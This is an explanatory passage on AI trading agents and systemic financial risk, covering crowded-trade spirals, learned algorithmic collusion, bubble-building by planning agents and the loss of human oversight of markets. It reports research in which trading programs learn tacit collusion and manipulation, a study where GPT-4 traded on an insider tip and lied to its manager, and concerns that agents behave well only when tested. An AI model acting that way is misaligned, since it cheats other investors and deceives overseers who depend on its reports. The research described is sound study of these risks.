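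Price impact was highest in the week after the losses. Khandani and Lo suspect that high-frequency funds, which had no obligation to keep quoting, withdrew after losing money. Two parts of the spiral, the number of funds reacting and the price impact of each sale, therefore increased within a few weeks. The rewards for staying in the market were large. Khandani and Lo's simulated market maker earned 8.96% in five days on the positions it opened on 9 August, although a real trader probably couldn't have achieved that.

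Khandani and Lo stress in both papers that all this evidence is indirect, and nobody has publicly established who sold first or why. A firm with losses on subprime mortgages may have needed cash and sold its most liquid holdings. Or several managers may each have decided to borrow less as a precaution, without knowing how many others held the same shares. The second possibility fits the worry about prudent firms much better, but we can't tell from the price data which one happened. In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by the second paper they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

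August 2007 is good evidence that shared methods and borrowed money can lead firms to sell at the same time without any agreement between them. It is weaker evidence of danger to the public, because for two days the damage fell almost entirely on the funds themselves, and Thursday's fall in the wider market had other plausible causes, including a French bank's decision to suspend withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds.

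### A model in which fragility outruns AI adoption

Economists have since tried to work out what happens to this kind of fragility as more firms adopt AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, present a model in which it grows faster than adoption does. The central quantity is

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ is the degree to which their systems make the same errors. The feedback β is how strongly a wrong price changes the asset's real value, and λ′ is price impact. In the model, extreme losses grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), which has the same form as the multiplier for the spiral above, with r in place of k. Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with a feedback loop produces a multiplier of this form.

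The mechanism starts with an error that the AI systems share, which doesn't cancel out as independent errors would. Say the systems are all too pessimistic about a company. They sell, and the share price drops below what the company is worth. The lower price makes borrowing more expensive for the company, so its actual worth falls too. When the systems are retrained on data that include this decline, they become even more pessimistic.

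Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. An example with these values of ρ and β and an invented price impact of 0.5 shows how the result arises. With 35% of institutions using AI, r is about 0.12 and extreme losses are 13% larger than without AI. Doubling adoption to 70% doubles r but more than doubles the extra loss, to 31%. If price impact also drops to 0.4 as adoption grows, the extra loss is 42%. The paper's own range for the extra loss is 18% to 54%.

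This result depends on three assumptions. First, the AI systems must share errors, or more adoption adds no common mistake. Second, prices must feed back into real values. If β is zero, r is zero, and shared errors make prices more volatile but are not multiplied. Third, price impact must fall as adoption rises. Otherwise r would grow only in proportion to adoption, though the multiplier would still accelerate, as it did in the step from 13% to 31%.

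The assumption about price impact is the hardest to accept. In the model, market makers can partly predict the orders of similar AI systems, so they charge less to trade with them. Meng and Chen describe this as AI eroding market depth. But they define price impact, λ, as the inverse of depth, so a lower value means a deeper market, which would normally be safer. Lower price impact also makes each round of the selling spiral smaller, yet it makes r larger in their formula because λ is in the denominator. The claim that r grows faster than adoption therefore seems doubtful, though the more modest claim that losses accelerate as r rises does not depend on that one.

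The fuller version of the model adds a tipping point. Managers are more likely to be dismissed for losing money with an unusual strategy than for losing it alongside everyone else. If this pressure to conform becomes strong enough, AI adoption jumps to a much higher level. Staff who rely on AI also get worse at judging investments without it, so easing the pressure later doesn't restore the earlier variety of strategies.

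Meng and Chen test parts of this on the quarterly holdings that large US investment managers must report. They score the similarity of two portfolios from 0 for no holdings in common to 1 for identical proportions. The score averaged 0.089 up to late 2016 and 0.100 from then to 2022, and the overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The growth of a few very large technology companies would produce the same pattern even without AI. The estimate that 70% of institutions use AI comes from this trend towards similar portfolios, so it isn't independent evidence that AI caused the trend.

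A more direct test compares how far managers' returns differ from one another in calm and stressful quarters. If AI users share errors, the gaps between them should stay about the same under stress. The variation among AI users was 1.08 times as large in stressful quarters as in calm ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among other managers it was 1.41 times as large. This fits the model, but the sample contains few crises, and quarterly reports would miss an episode as short as August 2007. The paper's figures for price movements within a single day come from the model, not from market records.

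Other simulations suggest that more AI traders can make a market deeper in the ordinary sense. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used reinforcement learning to train AI traders in a simulated market based on ten US shares. The traders absorbed temporary shocks to supply, so prices reacted less to them. As the number of traders grew, the benefit fell short of what perfectly rational traders would have provided, because each learner's random experiments moved prices and corrupted the data the others were learning from. Many similar learners can therefore interfere with one another's learning even if they never sell together, but in this simulation they still improved the market.

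### Reasons to expect more variety

Firms have a strong reason to avoid crowded trades, which are positions that too many others already hold. The more money follows a strategy, the less each user earns from it. The simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13% a day in 2007. Over the same period, the funds most likely to use such strategies grew to more than $160 billion in assets. A firm would avoid this decline in returns if its AI found a strategy that its rivals' systems had missed.

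In the years before 2007, though, managers typically responded to lower returns by borrowing more. A fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what the simulated strategy had earned at 2:1 in 1998. Firms do have an incentive to be different, but borrowing is easier than finding a new idea, and it makes a crowded trade much more dangerous. Firms also have to know that a trade is crowded before they can avoid it. Khandani and Lo, who think few firms knew this before August 2007, expected a repeat to be milder because investors had since learned how large the sector was.

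Sceptics can also point out that crowding is older than AI agents. The funds of 2007 used conventional statistical models, and Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators got into similar trouble with bonds in 1998. This history makes it harder to argue that AI creates a new kind of danger, but it also shows that traders with similar strategies can end up selling together. It is still unclear whether AI will increase the number of traders who react in the same way.

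The risk of forced selling may differ between hedge funds and ordinary customers. A customer whose agent buys shares without borrowing never has to sell because of a 1% fall. A thousand such agents might still sell on the same headline, but their losses would not force them to sell more. Losses can force further sales if customers let their agents borrow, as some of those Barton and colleagues studied did, or tell them to sell whenever a share falls by a set amount.

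Proprietary data could also make trading strategies differ more. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information may make reactions to news more varied. They infer this from laboratory tests in which language models mostly followed their own signals rather than the crowd. Two banks that feed different data into the same model may well make different trades. This is less reassuring for retail agents, which mostly read the same public prices and headlines.

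Even for banks and hedge funds, different data help only if they lead to different holdings. Funds may buy the same share for unrelated reasons, but if they have all borrowed heavily, a fall in its price will make them all sell. Khandani and Lo believe that the worst losses in August 2007 hit the portfolios that overlapped most with the one that someone was liquidating, regardless of why their managers had chosen those holdings.

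## The view that trading algorithms will learn to coordinate

The funds that sold together in August 2007 lost money by doing so. But traders can also make money by acting together, and a program that learns from its own profits might learn to do this without anyone planning it. People who hold this view worry less about sudden crashes than about a few learning programs trading as if they belonged to a cartel, which would give everyone who trades with them slightly worse prices for years.

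The worry began with programs that set prices for ordinary goods. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, cited by Aldridge, Q-learning programs setting prices for competing sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any seller that cut its price. Financial markets look less suited to such coordination. A shop can see what its rival charges, but a trader sees only a market price that moves for many reasons, and often can't tell who moved it. Even so, according to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler noted while he chaired the SEC that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input.

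### Two informed traders in Kyle's market

The standard model of trading on private information comes from the economist Albert Kyle, who published it in 1985. An informed trader knows what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker sees only the sum of all their orders and sets the price accordingly:

price = expected value + λ × (informed orders + noise orders)

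Here λ is price impact. A large positive sum suggests that somebody has good news, so the market maker raises the price. Noise traders' orders hide the informed trader's order. Without them, the market maker could work out the asset's value from any order. A bigger order earns the informed trader a profit on more units, but it also pushes the price closer to the true value and leaves less profit on each unit.

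Suppose everyone expects an asset to be worth $10, and its actual value has a standard deviation of $1. Total noise orders average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Two informed traders learn that the value is $11. If each orders x units, the price rises by 2λx on average, and each earns x(1 − 2λx) on average.

If each trader takes the other's order as given, each orders x = 1/(3λ). The market maker's prices are right on average if λ = 2x/(4x² + 1). Both conditions hold when x² = 1/2, so each trader orders 0.71 units and λ is 0.47. This is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader can gain by changing only its own order.

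A cartel would choose the total order that maximizes the two traders' combined profit. With λ still at 0.47, that total is 1/(2λ) = 1.06 units, or 0.53 per trader. If one trader cheats while the other still orders 0.53, the cheater's most profitable order is about 0.80.

| Behaviour | Orders | Average price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | $10.67 | 0.236 and 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 and 0.53 | $10.50 | 0.265 and 0.265 |
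| One cheats | 0.80 and 0.53 | $10.63 | 0.298 and 0.199 |

The traders each earn 12.5% more when they hold back than when they compete. The price also ends up 50 cents below the true value instead of 33 cents, so other investors learn less from it.

The example overstates the cartel's advantage because it keeps price impact (λ) fixed at 0.47. At that level, the market maker would lose money to traders who hold back, and would eventually notice. If it adjusted, λ would rise to 0.50 and the cartel's advantage over competition would shrink from 12.5% to about 6%. Noise traders would lose more because of the higher price impact.

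### When holding back pays

A trader who cheats gains 0.298 − 0.265 = 0.033 in that round. Suppose its partner notices and trades competitively for ever after. The cheater then earns 0.236 instead of 0.265 in every later round, a loss of about 0.0295 each time. With a discount factor of ρ, all those later losses together are worth 0.0295 × ρ/(1 − ρ) today. Holding back pays if

0.0295 × ρ/(1 − ρ) > 0.033

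This requires ρ/(1 − ρ) to exceed about 1.125, so ρ must be above about 0.53. Programs that trade many times a day should meet this condition easily, because a profit that comes a few seconds later is worth almost as much as an immediate one.

The condition becomes stricter when there is big news. If the value is $2 away from what everyone expects, cheating gains four times as much, while the later losses stay the same on average, so holding back requires a discount factor of about 0.82. The condition also becomes stricter with more traders, because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose. When the news is of ordinary size, the required discount factor is 0.64 for five traders and 0.74 for nine.

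All of this assumes that a trader can tell when its partner cheats, but in Kyle's market it can't. Cheating by one trader raises the average price by 12.5 cents, while noise orders typically move the price by 47 cents. A high price may mean that the partner has cheated or only that noise traders happened to be buying.

In 1984, Green and Porter described a solution to this problem, which economists now call a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back as long as the price stays within a certain range. If the price leaves that range, everyone trades competitively for a while and then returns to holding back. The traders sometimes punish one another for a movement that was only noise, but the threat still discourages cheating if prices are informative enough.

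### Investors who ignore the news

Dou and colleagues add information-insensitive investors to Kyle's market, which makes prices much more useful for detecting cheating. These investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without asking why it moved. They might be small investors who trade on charts, or pension funds that hold a contract until it expires. When there are many of them, they take the other side of most informed orders, and price impact depends mainly on their number.

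This changes what happens when noise falls. In Kyle's original market, informed traders then have less noise to hide their orders in, so they place smaller ones, and the market maker moves the price more for each unit traded. This stronger reaction offsets the fall in noise, so noise moves the price as much as before. With many information-insensitive investors, price impact stays about the same, so less noise makes the price more informative. The following figures apply the paper's formulas to an asset worth $1 more than expected.

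| Market | Typical noise orders | Price movement from noise | Price movement from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's original market | 1 unit | 47 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Kyle's original market | 0.1 units | 47 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Many information-insensitive investors | 0.1 units | 0.02 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Many information-insensitive investors | 100 units | 20 cents | 12.5 cents |

Cheating is obvious only in the third case. Dou and colleagues prove that, for perfectly rational traders, price-trigger strategies can sustain coordination only if noise is low and there are enough information-insensitive investors. However, the low-noise market has so little noise that an informed trader's order, usually more than 100 units, is about a thousand times the typical noise order.

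### Two learning programs with no knowledge of each other

In their simulations, Dou and colleagues replaced the two informed traders with the Q-learners described earlier, whose tables list the last price, the last value and the present value. Neither program had any record that the other existed. Each received only the state of the market, its own orders and its own profits.

The market maker also had to learn, and used the previous 10,000 rounds to estimate how information-insensitive investors respond to prices and how much the total order reveals about the asset's value. Each round used a new asset, so nobody could carry a position forward. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each set of conditions and continued each one until both traders' strategies stopped changing.

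They measure coordination by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

At Δ = 0 the programs compete fully, and at Δ = 1 they earn as much as a cartel. In the quiet market with many information-insensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75, but the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. Price impact in that market hardly depends on what the traders do, as in the worked example, so even a perfect cartel of two could earn only about an eighth more than competitors.

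A profit of this size could have several causes, so Dou and colleagues looked for signs of punishment. After the programs finished learning, the researchers forced one to place a larger order for a single round. That program earned more in that round, and the other lost. In the next round both programs traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. They then returned to holding back.

The programs reacted in the same way to an unexpected burst of noise orders. They ignored a burst equal to 0.25% of a trader's average order. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to about equally aggressive trading in the next round, and to less aggressive trading in the round after that. A price trigger should behave this way, because the response depends on whether the price crosses a threshold and hardly at all on how far past it the price goes.

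The most convincing test removed the previous price from the programs' tables. Without it, they could not react to signs of cheating, and Δ fell to zero. If the profits had come from a general weakness in Q-learning, removing one piece of information would probably not have eliminated them.

### How programs learn to punish

Q-learners can coordinate using only a table in which the best action depends on the last price. Nothing in them represents a partner, an agreement or a threat. Here is a much simplified table based on the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.95. A price movement is "modest" if it took the price only part of the way towards the asset's value, and "large" if it took the price further. For simplicity, both traders compete for ever after a large movement.

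| Last price movement | Hold back | Trade aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Large | 4.70 | 4.71 |

After a modest movement, holding back forever is worth 0.265/0.05 = 5.30. Trading aggressively earns 0.298 now but leads to the bottom row, so it is worth only 0.298 + 0.95 × 4.71 = 4.78. After a large movement, trading aggressively is slightly better because the other program will do the same. A program that picks the higher number in each row will therefore hold back after a modest movement and punish after a large one.

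Dou and colleagues explain how the programs arrive at such a table. At first, both trade mostly at random. Aggressive trading looks best against a partner that picks its orders at random, whatever the last price was. So when random choices become rarer, both programs trade aggressively and the price moves a long way in most rounds. The programs' estimates in the bottom row fall to the competitive level.

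The estimates in the top row then change more slowly. Whenever the last price movement was modest, the programs still trade aggressively, which takes them back to the bottom row, where the estimates are low. This keeps lowering the top row's estimate for aggressive trading. The estimate for holding back hardly changes, because the programs rarely hold back and so rarely update it. Eventually the estimate for aggressive trading falls below the estimate for holding back, and both programs start to hold back. Prices then move only modestly, profits rise, and the estimate for holding back rises with them.

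The switch to coordination thus begins with an out-of-date estimate that later experience happens to confirm. This makes it more plausible that simple programs could learn to punish, since they don't need a theory of what the other program is doing. But it also makes the result depend on details of the learning process, such as how quickly random choices become less frequent.

Other results fit the punishment explanation. When Dou and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, Δ rose in the quiet market, as it should if programs hold back to protect later profits. Giving the programs a longer memory of prices and values strengthened coordination. Once there were four traders, adding more weakened it. However, the outcome is only approximately a Nash equilibrium, so perfectly rational traders might not carry out some of the punishments.

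### Caution learned from bad luck

In noisier markets the programs also earned more than competitors would, but without punishing each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively for a round, it gained at the other's expense, as in the quiet market. The other program didn't react. A rational trader in the first program's position would have realised that large orders are profitable, but neither program had learned this.

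The reason is a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. In the market with noise of 100 units, suppose again that the asset is worth $1 more than expected and that the other program holds back. An order of 125 units earns 62.5 on average, and typical noise moves that profit up or down by 25. The best order, 187.5 units, earns 70.3 on average, but typical noise moves its profit by 37.5. The best order therefore looks worse in a round with typical bad luck, when it earns only about 33 and the smaller order earns 37.5.

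Good luck and bad luck do not cancel out in a Q-learner's estimates. If a large order has done well by luck, the program keeps using it, and its estimate of the order's profit soon returns to the true average. If the order has done badly by luck, the program stops using it, as in the earlier toy example, and the estimate stays low. This affects large orders most because their profits vary the most. Over time the programs abandon them and settle on cautious trading, as risk-averse traders would.

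A lower learning rate reduces the problem. At a learning rate of 0.01, the last 100 tries of an action carry 63% of the weight in its estimate, so a run of bad luck can change the estimate a lot. At 0.001, they carry less than 10%. In the noisy market, Δ averaged about 0.7 when both programs had a learning rate of 0.01 and about 0.2 when both had 0.001.

*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) uses the term pseudo-collusion for traders who reach a cooperative outcome without punishing those who deviate, and applies it to the results of Dou and colleagues. The term fits the noisy markets well, but not the quiet one, where the programs do punish. The difference hardly matters to the people on the other side of the trades, but it is very important to anyone who wants to prevent the outcome, because hiding past prices would do little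 about over-pruning, and better learning might make punishment more reliable.

### Would a better program break the pattern?

A firm whose rival trades too cautiously can gain by switching to a better program, but both firms end up worse off if both switch. In the noisy market, when one program lowered its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and its rival stayed at 0.01, the first program's Δ rose from about 0.7 to 0.8 and the rival's fell from 0.7 to 0.2. When both moved to 0.001, both ended up at about 0.2.

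Dou and colleagues argue that this could keep programs crude. They ran a version in which each program also learned its own learning rate, and the programs tended to settle on high rates that preserved their joint profits. This seems the least convincing part of their argument. In practice, people choose a trading firm's software, and they can test larger orders on past data without waiting for the program to try them. A firm would also have to pass up an immediate gain, hoping its competitors would do the same. Over-pruning seems more likely where several firms buy a similar product and don't examine it closely than among firms that compete on the quality of their research.

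Coordination by punishment is harder to break in this way. In the quiet market, Dou and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Programs with different rates still coordinated, with Δ between about 0.3 and 0.8. In *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Wharton's interview with him and Dou, Goldstein says that similar algorithms help but aren't necessary for either mechanism. Regulators who looked only for traders using similar models could therefore miss this kind of coordination.

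The effect of adding traders to a noisy market is less clear. According to the theory in the March 2025 version of the paper, coordination should weaken as the number of traders grows, but Δ rises in the same version's simulations. Prices became more informative as traders were added, in both quiet and noisy markets, so new entrants seem to help other investors even when they don't bring profits down to the competitive level.

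### Profits at both ends of the noise scale

Together, the two mechanisms produce a U-shaped relationship between noise and coordination. With little noise, Δ is high because the programs can detect cheating. As noise increases, punishment works less well and Δ falls. With a lot of noise, Δ rises again because bad luck leads the programs to abandon more of the large orders. Almost all low-noise sessions showed punishment, and almost all high-noise sessions showed over-pruning.

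Punishment was the main mechanism when typical noise orders were below about three units, and over-pruning replaced it above about 20. By the paper's formulas, noise of 20 units moves the price by about four cents, while cheating moves it by 12.5 cents. The programs therefore stopped punishing well before noise was large enough to hide the cheating completely. Real markets with many unrelated orders are probably nearer the noisy end, where the programs' profits come from poor learning.

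When there were few information-insensitive investors, the simulations showed over-pruning at both low and high noise. This fits the theory, which predicts that prices in such a market are never clear enough to support punishment.

The two mechanisms also take money from different people:

| Market with many information-insensitive investors | Profit of each informed program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
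|---|---|---|---|
| Typical noise 0.1 units | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Typical noise 100 units | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Typical noise 250 units | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Only part of these losses comes from coordination, because informed traders know more and would win money from the others even if they competed. In the quiet market, where profits were about 10% above the competitive level, coordination accounts for only about 10 of the 108 that the information-insensitive investors lost.

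Other investors also suffer in less direct ways. When programs trade less aggressively, prices reflect less of their information and stay further from the asset's value. Dou and colleagues find that as coordination in the quiet market grew stronger with the discount factor, liquidity and price informativeness fell and mispricing increased. A company that uses its share price to guide an investment would get a worse signal, even if it never traded with the programs.

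This weakens the argument that AI improves markets. More capable systems may discover more about what assets are worth and still leave prices less accurate, because they profit from trading on only part of that information. The simulations show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. Critics have questioned the very long training and the methods for identifying collusion. The July 2025 version of the paper had not been through peer review, although the American Economic Review had by then invited the economists to revise and resubmit it.

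### Building a bubble together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes programs that do harm by trading too much, unlike those in the simulations discussed so far, which did harm by trading too little. These programs can plan ahead, taking into account how today's orders will affect later prices and profits. They target trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The model also includes arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

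An invented example shows how such a plan could work. An asset is worth $10, and every unit bought or sold moves its price by 10 cents. Two speculators buy five units each, which raises the price to $11. Trend-followers respond to the rise by buying 20 units, which takes the price to $13. The speculators then sell their ten units, and the price falls to $12. They paid $11 a unit and received $12, so each made $5, while the trend-followers paid $13 a unit for an asset worth $10. Arbitrageurs with enough money could have prevented this by selling as soon as the price passed $10.

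The plan also works in reverse. Speculators can sell together, wait for trend-followers to push the price far below the asset's value, and then buy. Dou calls this a negative bubble.

Such a plan is harder to sustain than holding back, and Dou identifies two obstacles. One is that the plan becomes unattractive once the bubble is large. In the example, a speculator who sells just before its partner gets $12.50 a unit and makes $7.50 instead of $5. The partner gets $12, or less if the falling price makes trend-followers sell too. Each speculator therefore has a reason to sell early, and if each expects the other to do so, they may never start the plan.

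The other obstacle is that punishment is weak. If a speculator fails to do its part and no large bubble forms, the others can take little away from it.

In Dou's simulations, programs with planning modules overcame these obstacles without communicating. They learned a more elaborate set of price triggers for building the bubble and selling afterwards. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created and exploited bubbles, and the market became much more fragile.

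This result links coordination among algorithms to the fear of sudden selling. The sharp fall at the end of a bubble would look much like a spiral of forced selling by funds, except that here the sellers profit. Trend-followers who had borrowed money could then be forced to sell, making the fall worse.

The result also depends on trend-followers who keep buying into bubbles that cost them money. People may keep doing this for a long time, but trend-followers that learn from losses would probably trade less after a few bubbles, which would make the strategy less profitable. LLM agents that read price charts and news about recent gains could be easier to exploit if they repeat the same mistake for every customer.

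### Market makers that learn their spreads

The informed programs that Dou and colleagues studied face market makers who compete perfectly with one another. They point to a related study in which Colliard, Foucault and Lovo reverse this arrangement and examine how a few Q-learning market makers, who serve the whole market, use their power over prices. These market makers can also learn coordinated strategies in settings where standard theory predicts competition.

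Market makers can coordinate by keeping their spreads wide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of them quote a spread of six cents, when three would cover their costs, and share 100 trades a round. Each earns 3 cents on 50 trades, or 150 cents. If one narrows its spread to five cents, it gets all 100 trades and earns 200 cents. If this starts a price war that brings both spreads down to four cents, each earns 50 cents a round from then on. Compared with staying at six cents, the one that undercut gains 50 cents once and loses 100 in every later round, so staying is more profitable if the discount factor is above one third.

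This threshold is lower than the 0.53 for the informed traders, and market makers can also detect cheating much more easily. An informed trader has to guess from a noisy price whether someone placed a larger order, whereas a market maker can immediately see a narrower spread in the order book, even if it doesn't know who posted it. Fast quoting makes undercutting less rewarding, which is worse for customers. A rival can match a narrower spread in a fraction of a second, so the market maker that posted it may win very few extra trades.

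In practice, algorithms seem most likely to coordinate here, because few firms do the job, they trade with one another all day, and their programs can respond almost immediately.

Supporters of automation rely on entry by a third firm as a safeguard, and it may still work. The threat of a price war deters a newcomer only if the newcomer expects to lose from one. A simple program that always quotes one cent above its costs would not react to the threat. But its owner would need fast connections and enough capital to survive the war, and would have to resist replacing it with a program that learns to earn more.

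## The view that people will lose understanding and control of markets

Some people see the loss of human understanding of markets as a danger in its own right, whether or not AI agents collude or sell together. For example, a market-making program might learn to keep its spread wide. Its owner sees a steady profit, but nothing in the accounts shows that the profit depends on the threat of a price war, and the customers who pay too much don't know whom to blame. People who hold this view expect AI to make such situations common.

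Understanding and control involve four separate abilities: predicting what a system will do, explaining afterwards why it did it, deciding who is responsible, and intervening in time to prevent harm. People can have one without the others. For example, a broker can switch off an agent even if it can't predict the agent's trades. An engineer may know exactly what a selling rule will do but fail to stop it in time because they are asleep when it runs.

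### Predicting what a system will do

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of numerical weights set by training. People can't work out its next trade by reading those weights, as they could by reading a fixed rule. Jonathan Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he argued that trading agents built on such networks could behave erratically.

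Hall starts from a 2014 experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise turn a program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The program's managers would struggle to tell whether it had made a mistake or found a pattern they had missed.

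Goodfellow and colleagues explained the error as the sum of many small changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program scores a share by adding up 1,000 inputs, each weighted 0.01 or −0.01, and buys if the score is positive. The score starts at 0.4. If every input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. If every input instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1, to −0.6, and the program sells.

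Hall thinks either bad luck or malice could cause such a reversal. In this example malice is the greater worry, because random noise would almost never be large enough. Noise could be large enough in a crisis, when many prices move together and their effects on the score may no longer cancel out.

Testing on past data helps only if the future resembles the past. Hall notes that Long-Term Capital Management's risk calculations left out data from volatile periods such as 1987. A safer approach is to use neural networks to search for trading signals and simpler programs to trade on them. Hall understood this approach to be already in use in 2024. Firms would give up some profit but could predict how their programs would behave.

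### An agent that profits from instability

Hall also describes a hypothetical agent called Flo, which trades on predictions of what other traders will do and largely ignores what assets are worth. If Flo predicts more selling, it sells an asset even if it is already cheap. Flo would profit when prices swing widely, so it might learn to make a shock worse, and its managers might see no sign of this on a normal day.

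Even a thousand tests on calm days could fail to reveal that a trading AI would try to provoke a crash after a shock. Suppose the AI would earn 50 from a crash, and that selling heavily to provoke one costs 5. On a normal day, heavy selling raises the chance of a crash from 0.1% to 0.3%. That increase is worth only 0.1 to the AI, so it doesn't sell. After a shock, heavy selling raises the chance from 10% to 30%, which is worth 10, so the AI sells.

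Flo would need experience of crashes to learn this, and real markets rarely crash. But a firm could provide that experience by training Flo in a simulated market, and an agent built on a language model would already have been trained on accounts of traders who profited from crashes. In Dou's simulations, programs built bubbles and then sold to trend-followers, which makes it more plausible that a profit-seeking program could learn to destabilise a market.

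Hall points out that human traders already have the same incentive, and that rules against market abuse restrain them. He suggests training agents on the rule book and then testing whether they follow it because they are committed to it or only to avoid getting caught. The testing seems much harder than the training, because an agent that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

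In 2024, Hall stressed that he was describing future risks and saw none of this in the market. In October 2025, he told members of the UK Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI, according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. That November, Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The concern has grown because firms plan to use more of these systems, although no one has found a real case like Flo.

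### Explaining a trade afterwards

A common way to explain a network's decision is to credit each input with part of it. One method, based on the work of the economist Lloyd Shapley, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the decision changes when each one is added. Here it is for two invented programs that react to falling prices and bad news:

| Situation | First program | Second program |
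|---|---|---|
| Price falls, no bad news | Sells 50 | Sells nothing |
| Bad news, no fall | Sells 50 | Sells nothing |
| Both | Sells 100 | Sells 100 |
| Credit to each input when both happen | 50 | 50 |

In the second program, whichever input comes first changes nothing and the other adds 100, so each gets an average credit of 50. The two explanations are therefore identical, but only the first program will sell the next time the price falls without bad news. A correct explanation of one trade may thus be little help in predicting the next. As Hall warns, the same simple interpretation can fit several models that differ in subtle ways.

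Language models can give their reasons in words, but the reasons may be false. The best-known example in trading comes from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, trade shares for a simulated company. The company's manager wrote that it was doing badly and needed better results, and GPT-4 searched for promising trades without success. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

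GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and consistently hid the real reason in its reports to the manager. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it kept lying in about 90% of the cases in which it had already lied. The researchers could see the deception because the model discussed the tip in a private space they had given it for reasoning.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4. They also don't show how often an agent would break the law at a real broker, since the researchers designed the situation to put the model under pressure. But the experiment did show that a trading agent could give its manager a false explanation without being told to lie.

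In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also concealed insider trading. They built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to identify deception. Across several kinds of deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations, but they still considered it too weak to rely on. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked models to act as the head of a financial company that could misuse customers' money to repay its debts. The models differed widely in how often they did so.

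Nearly half of the firms using AI in a 2024 survey of UK financial services reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey covered AI of every kind, so it is weak evidence about trading in particular.

Even if every firm could fully explain its own trades, people might still be unable to explain a market crash. Each firm holds only its own records, and investigators of past crashes needed months or longer to combine records from different firms.

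### Deciding who is responsible

Regulators are fairly clear about who is responsible for a single agent. In October 2026, four UK regulators stated jointly that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Hall argued similarly in 2024 that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that results from the difference between them, and can't excuse that harm by saying the model departed from its simplified explanation.

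According to Legal 500, Hall's November 2026 speech placed AI agents in a long tradition of delegation. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person has different aims and can't be fully observed by that person. Investors already have this problem with human fund managers. Hall used three case studies to argue that the risk is old, even if AI brings a "new age of delegation". He called for good governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules, and did not ask for new ones.

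Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had seemed less satisfied with existing rules in June. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, she said the Bank's frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that better ways to hold people accountable might be needed.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several companies contribute to one trade. A customer may write the instructions, a broker may supply the software and an AI company may supply the model. In a 2026 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. For such systems, 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, Legal 500 reports. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy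 Committee considers questions of liability and compensation unresolved. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned in a November 2026 speech that a bank may not know whether the customer authorised an agent, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

Existing rules work least well when no single agent has done anything wrong. If 10,000 customers' agents each sell a few shares for sensible reasons and the price collapses, it is unclear who is responsible for the collapse, even though each customer is responsible for their own sale. Laws that depend on what a trader intended are also hard to apply. Hall's comparison with delegation to people is less helpful here, because the harm could occur even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

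### Intervening in time

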